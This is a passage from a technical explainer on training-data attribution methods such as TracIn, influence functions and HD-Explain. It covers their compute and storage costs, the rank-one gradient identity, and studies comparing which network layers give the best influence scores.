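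Ma and Nyarko do most of the computation before receiving a query. For each training example of interest, they make two copies of the trained model and train both for more steps on the whole dataset, giving the example slightly more weight in one copy and slightly less in the other. They store the resulting parameter shifts. To score the example for a query, they run the query through both shifted models and compare the outputs, which doesn't require the query's gradient. With enough steps and suitable damping, the difference approaches the damped influence function, so the method can estimate influence without inverting a Hessian.

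The method has so far been tested only on a network with 110,000 parameters trained on MNIST. Its linear datamodeling score was 0.49, at least as high as those of the strongest existing methods on that benchmark. Its correlation with leave-one-out retraining was only 0.022, and the other methods did no better.

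## Why do these scores cost so much, and what does using one layer save?

TracIn and influence functions both compare the query's gradient with the gradient of every training example. This takes a lot of computation because the gradients are very long and there are many of them, even though each comparison involves only multiplications and additions. Researchers therefore often compute the scores using only one layer, usually the last.

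### Four costs

Computing an example's gradient takes a *forward pass*, which runs the example through the network to find its loss, and a *backward pass*, which works back through the layers to find the derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Training uses both passes too, but it needs only the average gradient of each batch, and standard software adds the gradients together as it goes. TracIn and influence functions need each example's gradient separately. Computing these gradients once for the whole training set takes at least as much work as one *epoch*, a full pass of training over the data.

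Keeping the gradients for later queries takes storage. With $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters, the store holds $n \times p$ numbers.

When a query arrives, the computer normally has to read back every stored gradient, because any training example could have the highest score. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) timed this in *LoRIF* for 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, using gradients that an existing method had already compressed. Loading the gradients took about 96% of the 211-second total. The 1,000 queries shared that loading time, but a single query would have needed nearly all of it.

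Influence functions also need the inverse Hessian. The Hessian has one row and one column for each of the $p$ parameters, so it holds $p^2$ numbers. Hammoudeh and Lowd estimate that inverting it directly takes around $np^2+p^3$ operations.

Koh and Liang avoided building the matrix. In the influence formula, the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient, $\nabla L(z_t)$, is the same for every training example. One can therefore solve

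$$H s = \nabla L(z_t)$$

for the vector $s$ once, and then take the dot product of $s$ with each training gradient. An iterative solver starts from a guess for $s$ and keeps correcting it. Each correction needs only the product of $H$ with some vector, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in that vector's direction. Software can compute this product for about the price of a few gradients, and the memory needed falls from $p^2$ numbers to about $p$.

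However, $s$ depends on the query, so every new query needs a new solve. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a single solve can take several hours and that the solver can diverge if the damping is too small. They add that for many queries, influence functions may even be slower than methods that retrain many models. Those methods do the retraining once and then only run each query through the stored models.

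TracInCP doesn't need the Hessian, but it needs a new gradient for the query and every training example at each checkpoint. Using $k$ checkpoints therefore takes $k$ times as much computation, storage and reading as using one. For CIFAR-10, Pruthi and colleagues trained for 270 epochs and used the parameters from every 30th, which gave nine checkpoints and 450,000 training gradients for 50,000 images. Following every training step would have taken 13.5 million gradients, one for each time that training used an image.

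### The figures for ResNet-18

ResNet-18 is small by current standards, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. At 4 bytes per number, one gradient takes 44 MB, the same as the network itself. The last layer turns 512 activations into ten class scores, so it has $512\times10$ weights and 10 biases, or 5,130 parameters.

| | Whole network | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 11 million | 5,130 |
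| One gradient | 44 MB | 20.5 KB |
| Gradients of all training images, one checkpoint | 2.2 TB | 1 GB |
| The same for nine checkpoints | 20 TB | 9 GB |
| Full Hessian | 480 TB | 105 MB |

The training images take up only about 150 MB as raw pixels, so their gradients at a single checkpoint take up more than 14,000 times as much space.

Restricting the scores to the last layer shrinks the gradients by a factor of about 2,100 and the Hessian by the square of that, about 4.6 million. It reduces the computing time by even more, because the time needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width, $p$. At ten trillion operations per second, $p^3$ operations would take about four years for the whole network and about a hundredth of a second for the last layer. Pruthi and colleagues could therefore compute the last layer's inverse Hessian directly in their CIFAR-10 experiment, without an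 iterative solver.

### Storing gradients or computing them again

A program can score the training set with the whole network without storing all 2.2 TB of gradients. It computes one training gradient, takes its dot product with the query's gradient, records the score and discards the training gradient before moving on to the next image. For ResNet-18, this *streaming* needs room for two gradients (88 MB) and a list of 50,000 scores, on top of what the network needs to run. This is why Hammoudeh and Lowd can give TracInCP's working memory as proportional to $n+p$ rather than $n\times p$.

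Streaming takes more time because the program doesn't keep the training gradients, so it has to compute all 50,000 again when the next query arrives. It can use one pass for many queries by holding their gradients in memory and comparing each training gradient with all of them, but only if the queries are known before the pass begins.

Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) argue in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* for storing the training gradients, because someone who studies a finished model asks about many different behaviours over time and these gradients are the same for every query. The software library *dattri-LLM* works with or without stored gradients. If the gradients are stored, users can also try several attribution methods without running the model on the training data again.

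However, storing complete gradients may not save any time, because loading one from disk can take much longer than computing it again. Heo and colleagues computed training gradients of a language model with 32 billion parameters, compressed them and wrote the results to disk, which took 0.247 seconds per example on one B200 GPU. Each uncompressed gradient is 62.4 GB, so a fast solid-state drive, which reads perhaps 5 to 10 GB per second, would take about 6 to 12 seconds to load it.

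Recomputing gradients can also be faster than reading stored ones for ResNet-18. Reading 2.2 TB at 5 GB per second takes more than seven minutes. A forward and backward pass through the network takes roughly 3.3 billion operations per image, so a GPU that performs ten trillion operations per second could in principle recompute all the gradients in about 17 seconds. Real programs are much slower, particularly when they keep the gradients separate, but they could take twenty times as long and still take less time than reading the stored gradients.

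Storing gradients is therefore worthwhile only if the stored version is much smaller than the full gradients. The two ways to shrink it are to leave out layers and to compress the gradients.

### The rank-one identity

The last layer's gradient has a structure that makes it cheaper still. A fully connected layer takes a vector of activations $a$ and computes

$$u = Wa + b,$$

where $W$ is the matrix of weights and $b$ the vector of biases. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output $u$. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss only by multiplying $a_j$ and adding the result to $u_i$, so the chain rule gives

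$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = g_i a_j, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla_W L = g a^\top.$$

The gradient is a large matrix, but two short vectors determine all of it. Every row is a multiple of $a$, so mathematicians call it a matrix of *rank one*. Now take a second example with activations $a'$ and output gradient $g'$. The dot product of the two weight gradients is

$$\sum_{i,j} g_i a_j\, g'_i a'_j = \Big(\sum_i g_i g'_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j a_j a'_j\Big) = (g\cdot g')(a\cdot a').$$

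The gradient with respect to the biases is $g$, which adds $g\cdot g'$ to the dot product. The total for the layer is $(g\cdot g')(a\cdot a'+1)$.

Pruthi and colleagues derive the identity for the weights and use it to speed up TracIn. The identity is exact. For ResNet-18's last layer, we need to store only the 512 activations and 10 output gradients of each training image. These 522 numbers replace 5,130, which reduces storage from 1 GB to about 104 MB per checkpoint. Comparing two images also takes about a tenth as many multiplications.

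The 522 numbers are enough for influence functions too. If we arrange the part of $s$ that belongs to the weights as a matrix $S$ with the shape of $W$, its dot product with a training gradient $ga^\top$ is $g^\top S a$. The biases add the dot product of $g$ with the rest of $s$. The program therefore never has to write out the training gradient, but it loses the saving in multiplications.

With the cross-entropy loss, the last layer doesn't require a backward pass either, because both $a$ and $g$ can be computed from the forward pass. The output gradient $g$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, with one subtracted from the entry for the correct class.

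Suppose a model with three classes, frog, cat and deer, gives the query probabilities of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04. Its predicted label is frog, so the query's output gradient is $(-0.1,\,0.06,\,0.04)$. One training image shows a frog, and the model gives it probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its output gradient is $(-0.3,\,0.2,\,0.1)$, and the dot product with the query's is 0.046. Another training image shows a cat, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Its output gradient is $(0.3,\,-0.4,\,0.1)$, and the dot product is −0.05. Suppose also that each training image's activations have a dot product of 49 with the query's. Adding 1 for the bias gives 50, and multiplying this by the gradient dot products gives scores of 2.3 for the frog and −2.5 for the cat. The frog is therefore a proponent and the cat an opponent, even though their activations are equally similar to the query's.

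Pruthi and colleagues note that storing the two vectors separately prevents the use of libraries for *nearest-neighbour search*, which can find the highest dot products in a large collection without checking every entry. These libraries take a single vector per example, so using one with TracInCP requires joining an example's gradients from all the checkpoints into one long vector. With nine checkpoints, this vector has 46,170 numbers for the last layer of ResNet-18 and about 99 million for the whole network.

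### The cost comparison in the HD-Explain paper

Sarvmaili and colleagues give HD-Explain's need for fewer computing resources as one of their main arguments for it. They compare it with three older methods and ask whether each could use the whole network, first in theory and then in practice. The practical test is whether a machine with a single A100 GPU could run the method to explain the predictions of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

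| Method | Whole network in theory? | Whole network in practice? | Upper limit on storage per training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Yes | No | Size of all the parameters |
| Last-checkpoint TracIn | Yes | No | Size of all the parameters |
| Representer points | No | No | Size of the last layer's parameters |
| HD-Explain | Yes | Yes | Size of the input data |

Some methods also have to solve an optimisation problem. Influence functions use an iterative solver. Representer points retrain the last layer with a penalty on large weights, and therefore explain a slightly different model from the original. TracIn and HD-Explain don't require any optimisation.

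The two "No" entries for influence functions and TracIn make sense if the method has to keep its gradients in GPU memory. The gradients take up 2.2 TB, more than 27 times the 80 GB on the largest A100. For a single query, "No" is too strong for last-checkpoint TracIn, because an A100 has far more memory than it would need to stream the gradients and compute exact scores for the whole network. "No" is more reasonable for influence functions, which would also need a long iterative solve for every query.

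Streaming was unattractive for the experiments themselves because there were so many queries. Sarvmaili and colleagues altered each of more than 10,000 training images in 30 ways, which gave more than 300,000 queries. Whole-network gradients for 1,000 queries take up 44 GB, so streaming in batches of that size would have meant about 300 passes over the training set, each with a backward pass for every image. They also used a GTX 1080 Ti, an older and smaller GPU than the A100, in a machine with 32 GB of memory, enough for about 700 of the 50,000 whole-network gradients. The entries for the A100 are therefore a judgement about feasibility, not a record of failed runs.

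HD-Explain avoids the problem by storing derivatives with respect to the input, plus one number per class. A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ input values and there are ten classes, so the method stores 3,082 numbers per image, or about 616 MB for the training set. That is roughly 1/3,600 of the space needed for the whole network's gradients, but about six times the 104 MB needed for the last layer's gradients with the rank-one identity. The limits in the table are upper bounds, and they are loose for methods that use only the last layer. HD-Explain mainly saves storage and reading, because it still needs a backward pass to the pixels for every training image.

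### Why the comparisons used the last layer

Sarvmaili and colleagues applied influence functions and TracIn only to the last layer so that both could handle a network with millions of parameters. For TracIn, they specifically cite "its high memory requirements." Pruthi and colleagues had earlier restricted influence functions to the last layer because of the Hessian.

The restriction also makes comparisons between the methods fairer. Representer points can use only the last layer, because the theorem behind them applies to linear models and no other part of the network can be treated as one. Sarvmaili and colleagues therefore added a version of their own method, HD-Explain*, which takes the last hidden layer's representation as its input instead of the pixels. HD-Explain* is the fairer comparison for last-layer TracIn, because the ordinary HD-Explain uses the whole network.

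Using only the last layer also suits the mathematics of influence functions. With the earlier layers fixed, the model is a logistic regression on the 512 activations, and its loss never curves downwards. Some damping, or a penalty on large weights, is still necessary, because adding the same number to all ten class scores leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged.

A calculation that uses only the last layer treats the layers below it as frozen, as Pruthi and colleagues point out. The scores then estimate how an example affects the prediction through the last layer's weights alone, although in training the same example also shaped the 512 activations. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that ignoring that effect can make the scores much less accurate.

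### When one layer is still too large

The last layer of ResNet-18 is tiny because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. Pruthi and colleagues also applied TracIn to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images. This network's last layer takes in 2,048 activations, so it has about two million parameters. Storing its gradients for every training image would take more than 10 TB per checkpoint, and its Hessian would take about 17 TB. The rank-one identity reduces each gradient to 3,048 numbers, or about 16 GB per checkpoint for all the images. Pruthi and colleagues compressed each gradient further, to 1,472 numbers, and used three checkpoints.

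The identity also extends to layers that apply the same weights many times. A convolutional layer applies them at each position in the image, and most layers of a language model apply them at each token. The gradient is then a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each position $t$:

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t a_t^\top.$$

The dot product of two such gradients compares every position in one example with every position in the other:

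$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T'} (g_t\cdot g'_s)(a_t\cdot a'_s).$$

For a layer with $N_i$ inputs and $N_o$ outputs, the separate vectors contain $T(N_i+N_o)$ numbers and the full gradient contains $N_iN_o$. The vectors therefore take less space when $T$ is smaller than $N_iN_o/(N_i+N_o)$, which is the rule given in *dattri-LLM*.

In ResNet-18, the early and late layers fall on opposite sides of this limit. In the version commonly used for CIFAR-10, an early layer works on $32\times32$ positions, with 576 inputs and 64 outputs at each. Its vectors would take 655,360 numbers, 18 times as many as its full gradient. One of the last convolutional layers has only $4\times4$ positions but 4,608 inputs and 512 outputs, so its vectors take 81,920 numbers, while its full gradient takes 2.4 million. Storing the smaller form for each layer gives an exact record of the whole network's gradient in about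 1.6 million numbers per image. This reduces the total storage from 2.2 TB to about 320 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk but is still 3,000 times the storage required for the last layer alone.

Saving space this way can make comparisons slower. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, has layers with 3,584 inputs and 18,944 outputs. For a passage of 512 tokens, the vectors take about a sixth of the space of the full gradient. But comparing two passages then involves $512\times512$ pairs of positions, and about 87 times as many operations as a dot product of full gradients. *dattri-LLM* therefore estimates the number of operations for both methods and, for each layer, uses the one that needs fewer. Building full gradients takes extra computation, but it saves time overall when the program compares each gradient with many others.

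The totals are far larger for language models. Heo and colleagues estimate that a single gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB in half precision, which uses 2 bytes per number. The gradients for one million fine-tuning examples would take 16,000 TB, and the full Hessian would take 128 million TB.

In language models, even one layer's Hessian can be too large to fit in memory. GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is very small by current standards, has layers with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. The Hessian of one such layer would take about 22 TB at 4 bytes per number. Li and colleagues calculate that compressing the layer's gradients to a sixteenth of their length still leaves a Hessian of more than 80 GB, and inverting it takes additional memory.

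Streaming is possible even for very large models, but it can be slow. On four H200 GPUs, *dattri-LLM* computed gradient dot products for 613 passages per second, each 512 tokens long, with a model of half a billion parameters, and for 6.9 per second with a model of 110 billion. These runs left out the embedding and output layers and compressed the gradients of the other layers. At those rates, a million passages would take about 27 minutes with the small model and 40 hours with the large one. Pretraining datasets are much larger. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the library processed about 50 passages per second. At that rate, one pass over 160 billion tokens, the amount Chang and colleagues searched, would take about 72 days.

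## What is lost by using only some layers, and which layers are best?

Restricting the scores to one layer makes them cheap, but it also changes what they measure. A dot product over all the parameters is the sum of the dot products over the separate layers. For last-checkpoint TracIn on a network with $K$ layers,

$$\nabla L(z_t)\cdot\nabla L(z)=\sum_{l=1}^{K}\nabla_{\theta_l}L(z_t)\cdot\nabla_{\theta_l}L(z),$$

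where $\theta_l$ are the parameters of layer $l$. A last-layer score keeps only the term for $l=K$. The other terms can be positive or negative, so leaving them out can reorder the training examples or turn a proponent into an opponent. For influence functions, the restriction also drops the entries of the Hessian that link the last layer's parameters to the rest.

The last layer's gradient depends only on an example's label and the activations that reach the layer. Two training images with the same label and activations therefore get the same score for every query, even if one of them changed the earlier layers far more. For example, if training on a few photographs led the early layers to detect a frog's mottled skin, and the network later recognises a query by that skin, a last-layer score includes the photographs' effect on the final weights but omits their effect on the skin detector.

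### Memorised images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested whether the last layer is enough to find memorised examples. A network has memorised an image's label if it gets the image right after training on it but would usually get it wrong otherwise. For an image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, they define

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained with } i]-\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained without } i],$$

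where $h$ is the trained model and the probability is over the randomness of training. This is the image's self-influence, measured by accuracy instead of loss.

To estimate memorisation, they trained 4,000 ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. Each network trained on a random 70% of the images, so they could compare networks that had trained on a given image with those that had not. They found that 18,099 images had a memorisation value above 0.25.

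They then tried a shortcut that was 720 times faster. They trained one network on all the images, kept its representations, and trained only a new last layer on each of the 4,000 subsets. This time just 38 images had a value above 0.25. The last layer had more than 200,000 parameters, so it was large enough to memorise. But the earlier layers had already placed the memorised images close to others with the same label, so a new last layer could classify them correctly without training on them.

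The shortcut still found 457 pairs in which a training image strongly influenced accuracy on a test image, but in most of these pairs the two images did not look alike. In the pairs found by retraining whole networks, the images usually looked alike, and the strongest pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same set.

Feldman and Zhang's shortcut measures the effect of leaving out an example while the earlier layers stay fixed. A last-layer influence function is meant to estimate the same effect, though Feldman and Zhang did not compute gradients. Their result is less of a problem for TracInCP, which also uses checkpoints from before the network had memorised the images.

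### Why high-loss examples dominate

The rank-one identity gives the dot product of two last-layer gradients as $(g\cdot g')(a\cdot a'+1)$, where $g$ and $g'$ are the output gradients and $a$ and $a'$ are the activations. The first factor depends heavily on how badly the model fits each example.

Take the earlier frog query, with probabilities of 0.9 for frog, 0.06 for cat and 0.04 for deer, and an output gradient of $(-0.1,\,0.06,\,0.04)$. Compare two training images of frogs:

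| | Typical frog | Odd frog |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities (frog, cat, deer) | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Output gradient | (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01) | (−0.9, 0.6, 0.3) |
| $g\cdot g'$ | 0.003 | 0.138 |
| $a\cdot a'+1$ | 60 | 20 |
| Score | 0.18 | 2.76 |

The typical frog's activations match the query's three times as well as the odd frog's do, but the odd frog's score is 15 times as high. The typical frog's gradient is tiny because the model has almost nothing left to learn from it.

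The formula also limits which examples can be opponents. If two examples have the same label, every term in $g\cdot g'$ is positive or zero, and so are the activations entering the last layer of a ResNet. Last-layer TracIn therefore counts every training image with the query's label as a proponent, however misleading it was. Koh and Liang's handwritten 7s showed the same pattern when the inverse Hessian was left out.

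Queries with the same predicted label tend to get similar lists of training examples. The length of a query's output gradient multiplies all its scores equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking. In a two-class classifier, the output gradients of all queries with the same predicted label point in the same direction, so only the activations can change the ranking, and training tends to make these similar within a class.

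Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, found that in a small network that classified news articles, the gradients of two test articles had an average cosine similarity of 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last. They describe influence scores as a similarity term multiplied by terms that depend on the loss. Using a different layer changes the similarity term, but high-loss examples still have an advantage because every layer's gradient is computed from the same output gradient.

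*The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) found that, for a classifier that tells dogs from fish, a few training images recur in the explanations of many queries. With influence functions, TracIn and datamodels, the images that appeared most often usually had a high loss, and the top ones were hard even for a person to classify. Since datamodels use retraining instead of gradients, the pattern is probably not just a product of the gradient formula. Ambiguous examples may actually affect many predictions, even if they explain little about any one of them.

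Removing such examples can make explanations worse. *Relative influence*, a variant of influence functions, penalises examples that have a large effect on the model overall. The average overlap between two randomly chosen explanations of ten examples each was 0.06 with relative influence and 0.16 with ordinary influence functions. Nematov and colleagues then trained a spam filter on data with planted rules, one of which labelled all French messages as spam. When a prediction follows a rule, a good explanation should include training messages to which that rule applies. These made up 82% of the top ten with influence functions and 30% with relative influence, because many of the messages that revealed the rule had a high loss.

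### The case for the first layer

Yeh and colleagues argued in 2022 that the last layer is a bad choice for language classifiers and the first is better. They based this on a *cancellation effect*. Suppose 55 training examples each push a parameter up by 0.01 and 45 push it down by 0.01. The sizes of these pushes add up to 1, but the parameter moves by only 0.1. TracIn still adds each example's push to its score, so many examples get large scores through a parameter that training hardly changed.

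For a set of parameters $W$, they define the cancellation ratio as

$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_c \eta_c\sum_i \lVert\nabla_W L(z_i,\theta_c)\rVert}{\sum_c\lVert W_{c+1}-W_c\rVert},$$

where $c$ runs over the checkpoints, $i$ over the training examples, and $W_c$ is the value of $W$ at checkpoint $c$. The numerator adds up the sizes of the pushes and the denominator measures how far the parameters moved. In the example above, the ratio is 10.

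Biases cancel the most because almost every example has a gradient on them. The news classifier had 21,222 parameters besides its word embeddings, of which 102 were biases. The biases had a larger total gradient than all the weights together, and a cancellation ratio of 16,789 compared with 2,555 for the weights. In the last layer, the biases add $g\cdot g'$ to the score, a term that does not depend on how similar the two examples' activations are.

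They then computed TracIn separately for each layer, without the biases, and tested the scores by deleting examples and retraining. The table gives the average change in the model's output for the correct class. Removing proponents should lower that output, and removing opponents should raise it.

| Layers used | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing proponents | Change after removing opponents |
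|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The first layer did about as well as the whole network. Removing the last layer's "opponents" made the correct class less likely, so they apparently weren't opponents. However, with only four layers, the experiment can't separate the effect of cancellation from that of depth, because the layers with less cancellation were also the early ones, which may be better for other reasons.

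### TracIn on word embeddings

The first layer of a language model is usually a table of *word embeddings*, with one row of numbers for each word or token. A text has a nonzero gradient only on the rows for the words it contains, so the dot product of two texts' gradients needs only the words they share. This gives TracIn-WE, the method that Yeh and colleagues propose. At each checkpoint, its score is

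$$\sum_{w\in x\cap x_t}\nabla_{\theta_w}L(z)\cdot\nabla_{\theta_w}L(z_t),$$

where $\theta_w$ is the row for word $w$. The embedding table of BERT-base, a 2018 language model, has 23 million parameters, but comparing two sentences usually involves only a few rows. A cheaper version keeps only the ten positions in each text with the largest gradients.

TracIn-WE does more than count shared words, because each word's gradient passes back through all the higher layers and so depends on the context. In one example, a model predicts whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, and several pairs contain the word "not". The dot product of the gradients for "not" was 0.34 between two pairs that used it to express dislike and had the same label. It was −0.12 when the labels differed, and −0.05 when the other pair used the word in the phrase "not only".

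Texts with no ordinary words in common can still get a score, because BERT adds the same start and end tokens to every input. The gradients for these tokens also pass through the higher layers, which combine information from the whole text. The dot product on these tokens was 1.15 for two pairs about finding something annoying or boring, which had the same label but no shared words, and −0.05 for an unrelated pair about playing the piano.

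Another test used a classifier of toxic comments and scored only the tenth of the training comments that shared the fewest words with the query. Removing the top proponents found by TracIn-WE changed the output by −0.018, compared with −0.006 for last-layer TracIn. Without the start and end tokens and other very common tokens, the change was 0.003, so TracIn-WE needed these tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the theory of cancellation, because every example uses the start and end tokens, just as it uses the biases, so their gradients should also cancel heavily.

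The main experiments compared TracIn-WE with last-layer methods on BERT models. The toxicity classifier experiment used 40 comments, removing between 10 and 100 training examples for each and retraining the model ten times per setting.

| Task | Scores used | Change after removing proponents | Change after removing opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Last-layer TracIn | −0.013 | 0.023 |
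| | Word overlap × loss term | −0.067 | 0.063 |
| | TracIn-WE | −0.100 | 0.149 |
| News topics | Last-layer TracIn | −0.021 | 0.028 |
| | Word overlap × loss term | −0.090 | 0.072 |
| | TracIn-WE | −0.166 | 0.130 |

A simple measure of word overlap, combined with the dot product of the output gradients, easily beat the last layer on both tasks. Word overlap failed on a third task, judging whether one sentence implies another, where a single "not" can reverse the answer. The ten-position version of TracIn-WE worked there, with changes of −0.198 and 0.169.

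TracIn-WE also shows which shared words produced a score. One training comment contained both "lazy" and "end it". "Lazy" contributed −7.6 of the comment's −9.2 score for one toxic query, and "end" contributed −3.12 of its −3.45 score for another.

Yeh and colleagues limit their conclusion about the last layer to classifiers in which training adjusts the whole model. They say it may not hold when only the last layer is fine-tuned or when the model generates text. The BERT experiments also compared only the first and last layers.

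### The 2025 reply

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested the layers between the first and the last on larger models. They used four models with between 355 million and 7 billion parameters, and eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests.

For each task, they took up to 4,500 training examples and flipped 20% of the labels. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They then scored every training example by its average influence on up to 500 validation examples, using the parameters of one group of layers at a time. They removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest scores, fine-tuned again and measured accuracy on new examples. They repeated everything with ten random seeds.

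The scores came from TracIn at a single checkpoint, the cosine similarity of gradients, and DataInf, a fast approximation to influence functions. The groups were the word embeddings, four equal blocks of attention layers, and the *classification head* (the last layer).

As in the 2022 study, the embeddings had the lowest cancellation ratios. But the ratio was a poor predictor of how well a layer group worked. Its rank correlation with accuracy after filtering was between −0.3 and 0.3 in every layer group of the three models for which the correlation was reported.

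They also prove that parameters with strong cancellation can help. Suppose a model has two parameters. A mislabelled and a correctly labelled training example have gradients of −0.5 and 1 on the first parameter, and −1 and 1 on the second, where they cancel completely. A validation example has a gradient of 1 on both parameters. Using the first parameter alone, TracIn gives the training examples scores of −0.5 and 1, a gap of 1.5. Using both, the scores are −1.5 and 2, a gap of 3.5. The second parameter separates the two examples well because their gradients on it have opposite signs.

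If the validation example's gradient on the second parameter were −1, the gap would shrink to 0.5. The theorem only shows that the extra parameter helps for at least one validation example, and Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that it can also hurt. The theorem disproves a general rule against cancellation, but it doesn't show that cancellation is usually useful.

The table lists the groups that ranked first or joint first when they averaged the scores. Layer numbers start at 0.

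| Model | Attention layers | TracIn | Cosine similarity | DataInf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 24 | Embeddings | 12–23 | 18–23 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 16 | 4–7 | 0–7 | 0–7 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 28 | 7–13 | 7–20 | 0–20 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 0–7 | Embeddings, 0–7 | 8–15 |

Early and middle attention layers did best in most of the larger models, though later ones did better in RoBERTa-Large. The classification head came last or joint last in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and method. On Mistral 7B, the best layers beat the worst by 10–15%.

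The evidence against the embeddings is weaker. The ten-position version of TracIn-WE tied for first among the TracIn scores on three of the four models. The embeddings also stayed frozen during fine-tuning, so their scores were based on changes that training could not make. This may have put them at a disadvantage compared with the 2022 experiments, most of which trained the embeddings too.

Filtering with TracIn on all the layers can do worse than removing examples at random. On QNLI, a GLUE task, Mistral 7B reached 72.1% accuracy after filtering with all the layers, while removing 30% of the examples at random gave 76.9%. Filtering with layers 0–7 gave 80.4%, and filtering with the head alone gave 71.0%. The head's scores probably dominated the average over all layers, so adding the better layers made little difference.

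On Llama-3.2 1B, no method beat random removal overall, even when it removed many of the mislabelled examples. Mislabelled examples clustered at both ends of the ranking, so some appeared to be among the most helpful. Vitel and Chhabra suspect that the model has too few layers.

They later found scores that did beat random removal on this model by using cosine similarity, combining scores differently, and using only certain LoRA matrices in layers 8 and 9. They chose those matrices because the most flipped labels were found using their scores. A developer with real data couldn't choose matrices this way because they wouldn't know which labels are wrong.

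### Voting instead of averaging

Vitel and Chhabra also changed how they combined the scores from different layers and validation examples. Averaging can hide a harmful example. If example A scores −3, −3 and 9 on three validation examples and B scores 0.5 on each, B has the lower average and is removed first, even though A harms two of the three predictions.

The *Rank* method ranks the training examples separately for each pair of layer and validation example, then adds up the ranks. For each pair, *Vote* gives $k$ votes to the training example with the lowest score, $k-1$ to the next lowest, and so on down to zero. It then removes the training examples with the most votes in total. With $k=1$, A gets two votes and B gets one, so A is removed first. Both methods ignore validation examples that the model gets wrong.

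With voting, TracIn on the classification head rose from 12th place to joint first on Mistral 7B, and from 10th to second on RoBERTa-Large. For Mistral 7B on QNLI, voting raised the head's accuracy from 71.0% to 83.8%, slightly above the 83.5% for layers 0–7 with voting. Much of the last layer's poor performance therefore came from averaging, and its gradients contain useful information about wrong labels.

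Some of the gap remained on other tasks. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the head reached 75.4% with voting, compared with 80.1% for layers 0–7 and 77.9% for random removal. Voting also made cosine similarity worse on Mistral 7B, so it isn't a general improvement.

### Middle layers in data selection

More recent evidence for middle layers comes from research on choosing fine-tuning data. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (Gu, Pang and Shen, 2026) reports that small changes to the wording or formatting of validation examples can greatly change which training examples gradient methods select. Its method, CIGA, searches for a layer whose gradients are large but change little when the wording changes.

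They write several versions of each validation example with the same content. For each layer $l$, they compute the average size of the update it would receive, $\mu_l$, and how much the update varies between versions, $\sigma_l$. They rescale both to make them comparable across layers, and pick the layer with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_l-0.7\,\hat\sigma_l.$$

CIGA then compares gradients in that layer only and combines the resulting ranking with one based on the similarity of the texts' meanings.

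On five benchmarks, the chosen layer was always between layers 12 and 16 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B, and between layers 18 and 23 of 36 in Qwen3-4B-Base. To measure stability, Gu and colleagues selected the top 5% of the training data with each of five wordings and averaged the overlap between the selections. The table shows the overlap and the average benchmark score after fine-tuning, with CIGA's text-similarity ranking left out.

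| Model | Gradients used | Overlap | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | All layers (LESS) | 48.2% | 46.4% |
| | One chosen layer | 56.4% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | All layers (LESS) | 40.0% | 73.0% |
| | One chosen layer | 47.0% | 73.3% |

Averaging the similarity scores from up to five layers improved the benchmark average by at most 0.22 percentage points over using one layer. Using only one well-chosen layer therefore lost very little in this setting.

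The stability result follows partly from the method, which picks a layer for being stable. A separate test gives more direct support for the middle layers. When data was selected with every third layer of LLaMA-2-7B, one at a time, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was highest around the middle layers. That test covered only one model and one benchmark.

CIGA used less compute than LESS because it used one checkpoint instead of four. It took 21.4 GPU-hours, compared with 74.1 for LESS. Computing the training gradients took 20 hours for CIGA's one checkpoint and 70 hours for LESS's four, or 17.5 hours each.

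### From filtering data to explaining one prediction

Vitel and Chhabra filtered the data by removing the examples with the lowest average influence over many validation examples, whereas an explanation shows the examples with the highest influence on one query. So a layer could be good at finding wrong labels that harm most predictions but poor at finding the examples behind a particular prediction.

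The benefit of voting may not carry over to a single query either. The classification head is one layer group, so nearly all of its improvement from voting must have come from combining many validation examples. With one query and one layer, there is only one ranking, so voting doesn't change it. One could combine the rankings of several layers for a single query, but the filtering experiments didn't test this.

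The 2022 deletion tests come closer to testing explanations, because they removed examples chosen for one query and measured the effect on that query. In those tests, word embeddings beat the last layer, and the later filtering results do not overturn that finding. Neither set of results shows that middle layers give the best explanations.

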